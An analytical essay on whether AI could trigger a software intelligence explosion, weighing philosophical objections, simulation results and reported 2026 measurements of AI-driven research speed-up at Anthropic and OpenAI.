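In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case, starting with the burden of proof. In a model that Nick Bostrom described in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such growth is so unusual that a few suggestive considerations can't make it credible, and compares it with the forecast of infinite population in 2026.

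Much smaller claims would still be alarming. Thorstad points out that a quantity doubling every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. If software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, the same growth takes less than four years without any acceleration. Efficiency isn't the same as intelligence, but a proponent can give up the claim of hyperbolic growth and still keep much of the conclusion.

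Thorstad then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- **Bottlenecks.** Rapid improvement in one part of a process soon leaves the slowest part in control.
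- **Physical limits.** Chips can't keep shrinking, and they need power and cooling.
- **Weak returns to computing power.** Exponentially faster computers have often brought only steady gains in what programs can do, as with chess ratings.

The first reason is correct, but all the estimates of r already include it. Even for computer chips, Thorstad's leading example, r was about five, well above the threshold for acceleration. But that figure overstates what AI researchers could do alone because, as Chan and colleagues note, research spending on chips paid for equipment as well as people.

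The argument about bottlenecks is a more general form of the dispute over compute. Davidson and colleagues find that if some tasks resist automation, growth can still be explosive, provided AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This result comes from a model, and nobody has measured which AI research tasks will be hardest to automate.

Physical limits on chips don't directly limit a feedback loop that improves only software, but there must be a limit to how much software can improve on a given chip.

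The last reason raises a question that supporters haven't answered well. Fifty years of doubling every two years multiplies computing power about 33 million times, and Thorstad asks in what sense machines have become 33 million times more intelligent. If they haven't, a large gain in efficiency might produce only a little more intelligence. But a software explosion depends on AI getting more research done, and a small gain in intelligence might increase research output a lot. Ho and Whitfill think the effect on r could be positive or negative. Brilliant researchers may be far more productive than average ones, which would raise r, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it.

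François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, argued from the history of science in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that exponential effort produces linear progress. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, yet by his reckoning physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. His explanation is that researchers take longer to learn what others have found, and that coordinating gets harder as their field grows.

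Eliezer Yudkowsky replied within days that this history leaves out the crucial step. Scientists have gained better tools, but their brains have stayed much the same, while an AI that redesigns itself could change how it thinks.

Chollet's pattern is compatible with Jones's equation whether r is above or below 1. If outside effort doubles every ten years, the level of technology doubles every 10/r years, and someone who counts each doubling as an equal step of progress will see a straight line in either case. Whether a loop can sustain itself depends on whether each step produces enough extra effort to produce the next. In science, the extra effort came from a growing population and bigger budgets, so Chollet's history doesn't show what happens when the discoveries themselves supply the researchers.

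### How many years of progress could fit into one

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the size of a software explosion as well as its likelihood. They imagine that a company deploys AI able to replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally good ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant. Their simulation has three main inputs:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
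- The returns r start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient (10⁶ to 10¹⁶) before it reaches its ceiling.

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling as software approaches the ceiling, until it reaches zero. Growth therefore follows a kind of S-curve and is not assumed to be endless.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
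|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

They assume that software has caused half of recent AI progress and additional compute the other half, so three years of AI progress in one year requires six years of software progress. An initial speed-up of just over 6 is enough for that, even if the pace then stays constant. On their logarithmic range of 2 to 32, the speed-up has a 60% chance of exceeding 6. It has a 17% chance of exceeding 20, which is needed for ten years of AI progress in one year.

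These are nearly the same as the results for one year in the table, so the jump when AI replaces human researchers seems to account for most of them. The feedback loop, which raises the pace in some runs and lowers it in others, matters more for the shorter bursts. Without it, the chance of three years of progress in four months would drop from 40% to about 21%, and ten years in four months would be impossible.

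With middling values, the acceleration can end early. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 10¹¹ times the starting level, r falls to 1 after about six doublings, when software is only about 70 times as efficient as at the start. If λ is 0.5 after allowing for the shortage of chips, progress by then is about a quarter faster than just after the initial jump. Progress then slows, although software could still improve more than a billionfold before reaching the ceiling. Raising the ceiling another thousandfold would prolong the acceleration by fewer than two doublings.

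The ceiling is largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose that developers train the first fully capable AI researcher with 10²⁸ operations, and estimate that its training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it was as efficient as human learning. They then add possible gains from better data and from learning algorithms better than the brain's. They estimated those gains by asking people how much room for improvement they saw and having others review the answers. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the author defending it agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

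Erdil and Barnett's tenfold limit would restrict the explosion to about one year of recent AI progress, given the roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Davidson and Houlden use. Davidson and Houlden's own range for the limit corresponds to 6 to 16 years. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either a limit about 10³⁰ times the starting level or a fundamentally new kind of AI.

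## Measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. By autumn 2026, there was also direct evidence from companies where AI does some of it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. OpenAI's data look less dramatic. Without human help, its agents finished fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

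### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The doubling comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

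The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15.

That interval reflects only one way of analyzing the data, and others gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgment, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true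 figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central figures, that share gives the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone that the AI Futures Project used. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic had credited human research for the gains it could identify behind its Mythos models' jump in ability.

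According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further and no strong diminishing returns. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so the public version gives little detail on bottlenecks. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" there.

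Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. A published chart therefore supports the 1.9 figure, but readers have to trust METR for the 80%. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

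Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an August report in which the company publicly said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

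A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a threshold. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the company was about to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

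### The share of research that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research is done by AI. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the rating method:

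1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% and did none of it fully autonomously. The obvious weakness is that Claude also graded its own role in the work. Using a separate copy for the grading helps a little, but both copies could make the same mistake about what counts as leading.

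The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude cannot grow exponentially for long because, like a test score, it cannot exceed 100%. It rose from 1% to 26% in six months, and at the same percentage growth rate it would have reached 100% by mid-November. A logistic curve through the same two points reaches about 92% in February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects a slower rise, with Claude leading internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps close to full automation by the end of that year.

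If the 26% of the work that is AI-led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast, with AI's help.

Cotra argues that the speed-up must be much larger than that. The argument goes as follows:

1. AI capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute isn't growing any faster, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.
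2. Researchers find better algorithms by combining their own labor with experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, it is now about tenfold.

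Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold boost, which fits surprisingly well. But people are bad at judging such boosts. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and cited research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

A tenfold boost is also hard to reconcile with the 26%. Even if Claude's quarter of the work took no time, people would have to do everything else more than seven times as fast as they could without AI. Perhaps they do, or perhaps Claude's ratings are too low. Or labor may matter more than experiments. If labor had twice the weight of experiments, a fourfold boost would be enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

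### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated something more concrete, how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results for two bands of task length, based on how long the work would take a person. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's success curve through both bands, using the geometric midpoint of each.

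| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve also became flatter, so the 80% horizon hardly moved. That last row is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extrapolates to tasks far shorter than those in either band. If October's 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months.

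Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

These figures are hard to turn into a speed-up because researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, which holds the success rate down, and because an agent that needs help with a task can still save most of the researcher's time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. For example, if an agent finishes 35% of six-hour tasks alone and each of the rest takes a researcher one hour of guidance, the average task takes 39 minutes of human time instead of six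 hours, a ninefold reduction.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that bottlenecks would probably keep overall research progress behind its measures of activity. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially, so nobody can say how many of the extra experiments came from agents.

### Naam's comparison of internal and benchmark horizons

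Naam's case that horizons are much shorter on real research rests on OpenAI's November data and similar figures from Google. His comparison has three steps:

1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and convert it into the time horizon that METR would be expected to find for a model with that score.
2. Take the company's internal data and find the length of task on which its agents succeed 80% of the time.
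3. Divide the first by the second.

For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. With the horizon from the AI 2027 scenario instead, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also reconstructed a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The crude fit to OpenAI's two bands gave 16 minutes, so Naam's figure for OpenAI looks reasonable.

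Much of the gap comes from requiring 80% reliability. METR's latest public figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and OpenAI's bands imply about 2.2 hours at that level, a ratio of 12. The choice of reliability level matters just as much for growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The fit for March to October also shows slower growth at 80%, but at 50% it gives a doubling every five months, not very far from METR's 3.6 months. Short tasks at a company can fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing access or an unclear request, and this lowers the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

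Naam takes up three objections in an addendum, and they have different force.

One possible explanation for the 33-fold gap is that the Epoch index is the wrong measure to convert into hours. The index has been rising about 14 points a year, while horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so the gap corresponds to some 21 points, or a year and a half of progress. That is too much for a slightly wrong score to explain. The conversion was made for tasks that a computer can grade, and it may not apply to a company's everyday research. In that case, Naam's ratio measures how different the two kinds of work are, which is close to his own conclusion.

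Another objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible to complete as given. That would cap the agents' success rate below 100% and make the 80% horizon come out much too short. In OpenAI's October figures, if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon on the others would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. If two-fifths were, it would be 2.4 hours, and most of the gap would disappear. Two-fifths seems like a lot, but the objection still matters, and an audit of the failed tasks could show how many were impossible.

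The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. This can't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, because each uses the same model on both sides of the comparison. But the results might not apply to Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. At tenfold growth a year, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to make up a 33-fold difference. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released any of comparable quality, and he calls this lack of disclosure irresponsible for a firm that expects AI to double its pace.

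Short internal horizons can coexist with doubled progress, because METR's assessment is about how fast models improve, while Naam's comparison is about what they can do unaided at a given moment. An assistant that fails at one in five 15-minute tasks can still speed up an expert who checks its work quickly. Naam's data count against forecasts based on the assumption that a 27-hour benchmark horizon means AI can be left alone with three days of research.

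### Delegation, automation, acceleration and explosion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in September 2026 that people were conflating four steps: delegating tasks to AI, automating a whole process, speeding up progress, and causing an explosion. Evidence for one step isn't necessarily evidence for the next.

The company data fit this distinction well. OpenAI's success rates and most of Anthropic's 26% reflect delegation. Neither company has automated the research process. At Anthropic, Claude did not do any category of work without people, and at OpenAI, people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

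*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents received the research questions of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, and the human researchers graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed and couldn't work out when to start over. Salvaggio argues that METR's benchmarks would miss this weakness because they use tasks with answers a computer can check.

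AI research can speed up before it is fully automated. If METR is right, the pace of progress has already doubled without full automation, and skeptics who expect no acceleration until then would be mistaken.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the doubling confirms that AI is already speeding up its own development, which he considers to have been obvious. He writes that he sees no clear bottleneck and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The result surprised him only because others hadn't expected it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

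*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published nine days later, is more careful in tone. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He points out that past observations are noisy and that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a long way.

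Mowshowitz and Narayanan disagree less about the third step than about how much one can infer from it about the fourth. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sees the same pattern among skeptics in general. He counts Narayanan among the "responsible" ones and argues that their best arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will go, but not the direction.

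### Three curves that contain the same doubling

A doubling in the pace of progress shows that something changed and, if METR's 80% is right, that AI's help is now large. It can't show whether the pace will double again in the next year, because at least three kinds of curve pass through the same points.

In a loop that is taking off, each gain in AI leads to a larger one. If the pace doubled again every year, it would be four times the old rate in late 2027 and eight times in late 2028.

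AI research may have sped up only once, when researchers got a much better assistant. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump could explain the public models, but says that the unreleased ones rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump when the Mythos models arrived and some lasting acceleration, with the later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This version seems to fit well.

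The step could be the temporary boost from reinforcement learning that *METR Time Horizons* described early in 2026, rather than an effect of AI speeding up research. METR's finding about total compute doesn't rule out a shift toward reinforcement learning within that total, although METR did see Anthropic's figures for each kind of training.

Under Jones's equation, if AI multiplied researchers' efforts once and the multiple then stayed constant, software would improve faster only for a while. The faster progress would use up the easier ideas, and the pace would fall back to what growth in staff and chips could support. With β at 0.4 and software efficiency previously tripling every year, a doubled pace would fall to 1.5 times the old one after about 11 months. This is the reason for Cotra's third step, and it makes a lasting doubling stronger evidence than a brief one.

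On a logistic S-curve, the absolute pace of progress doubles between 15% and 50% of the ceiling, then halves again by 85%. The slowdown takes as long as the speed-up. The midpoints of METR's two comparison periods are about 15 months apart. If the second midpoint, in April 2026, were also the curve's inflection point, the pace would return to its earlier level around the middle of 2027, and progress would keep slowing after that.

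Progress slows again on both the second and third curves, so neither leads to an explosion. After a single step, progress returns to the old rate and stays there as long as inputs keep growing. On an S-curve, it drops below the old rate because there is less left to improve.

| Later measurement | Loop taking off | Single step up | Middle of an S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain on an index like AECI (about 15 points before, 29 now) | Well above 29 and rising | Sinks back toward 15 | Sinks below 15 |
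| How much AI speeds up researchers | Keeps rising | Rises once, then stays level | May keep rising with less and less to show for it |
| Software gains from a fixed amount of compute | Each doubling comes sooner | Doublings slow to their old pace | Each doubling takes longer than it did before AI helped |
| Time from one major model to the next that builds on it | Keeps shrinking | Shrinks once, if at all | Could go either way |

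The first row is the easiest to collect and probably the least reliable. METR's interval, based on a year of models, was 1.5 to 2.8, so a fall from 1.9 to 1.5 could be noise, but a rise to 4 or a return to 1 should be visible by late 2027. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the index could flatten even if the models keep improving.

The second row requires an experiment rather than a survey. A company could randomly give some teams its newest AI and others last year's, then measure how long each takes to reach the same result. Repeating this every six months would show whether the speed-up is growing. The experiment would also test METR's 80% figure, which currently depends on evidence outsiders can't see.

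Even good measurements could mislead if companies slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the company expects its automation figures to change if developers coordinate. A deliberate pause would look like the top of an S-curve on every chart of finished models. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to see how much compute companies put into research and which projects they held back. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through.
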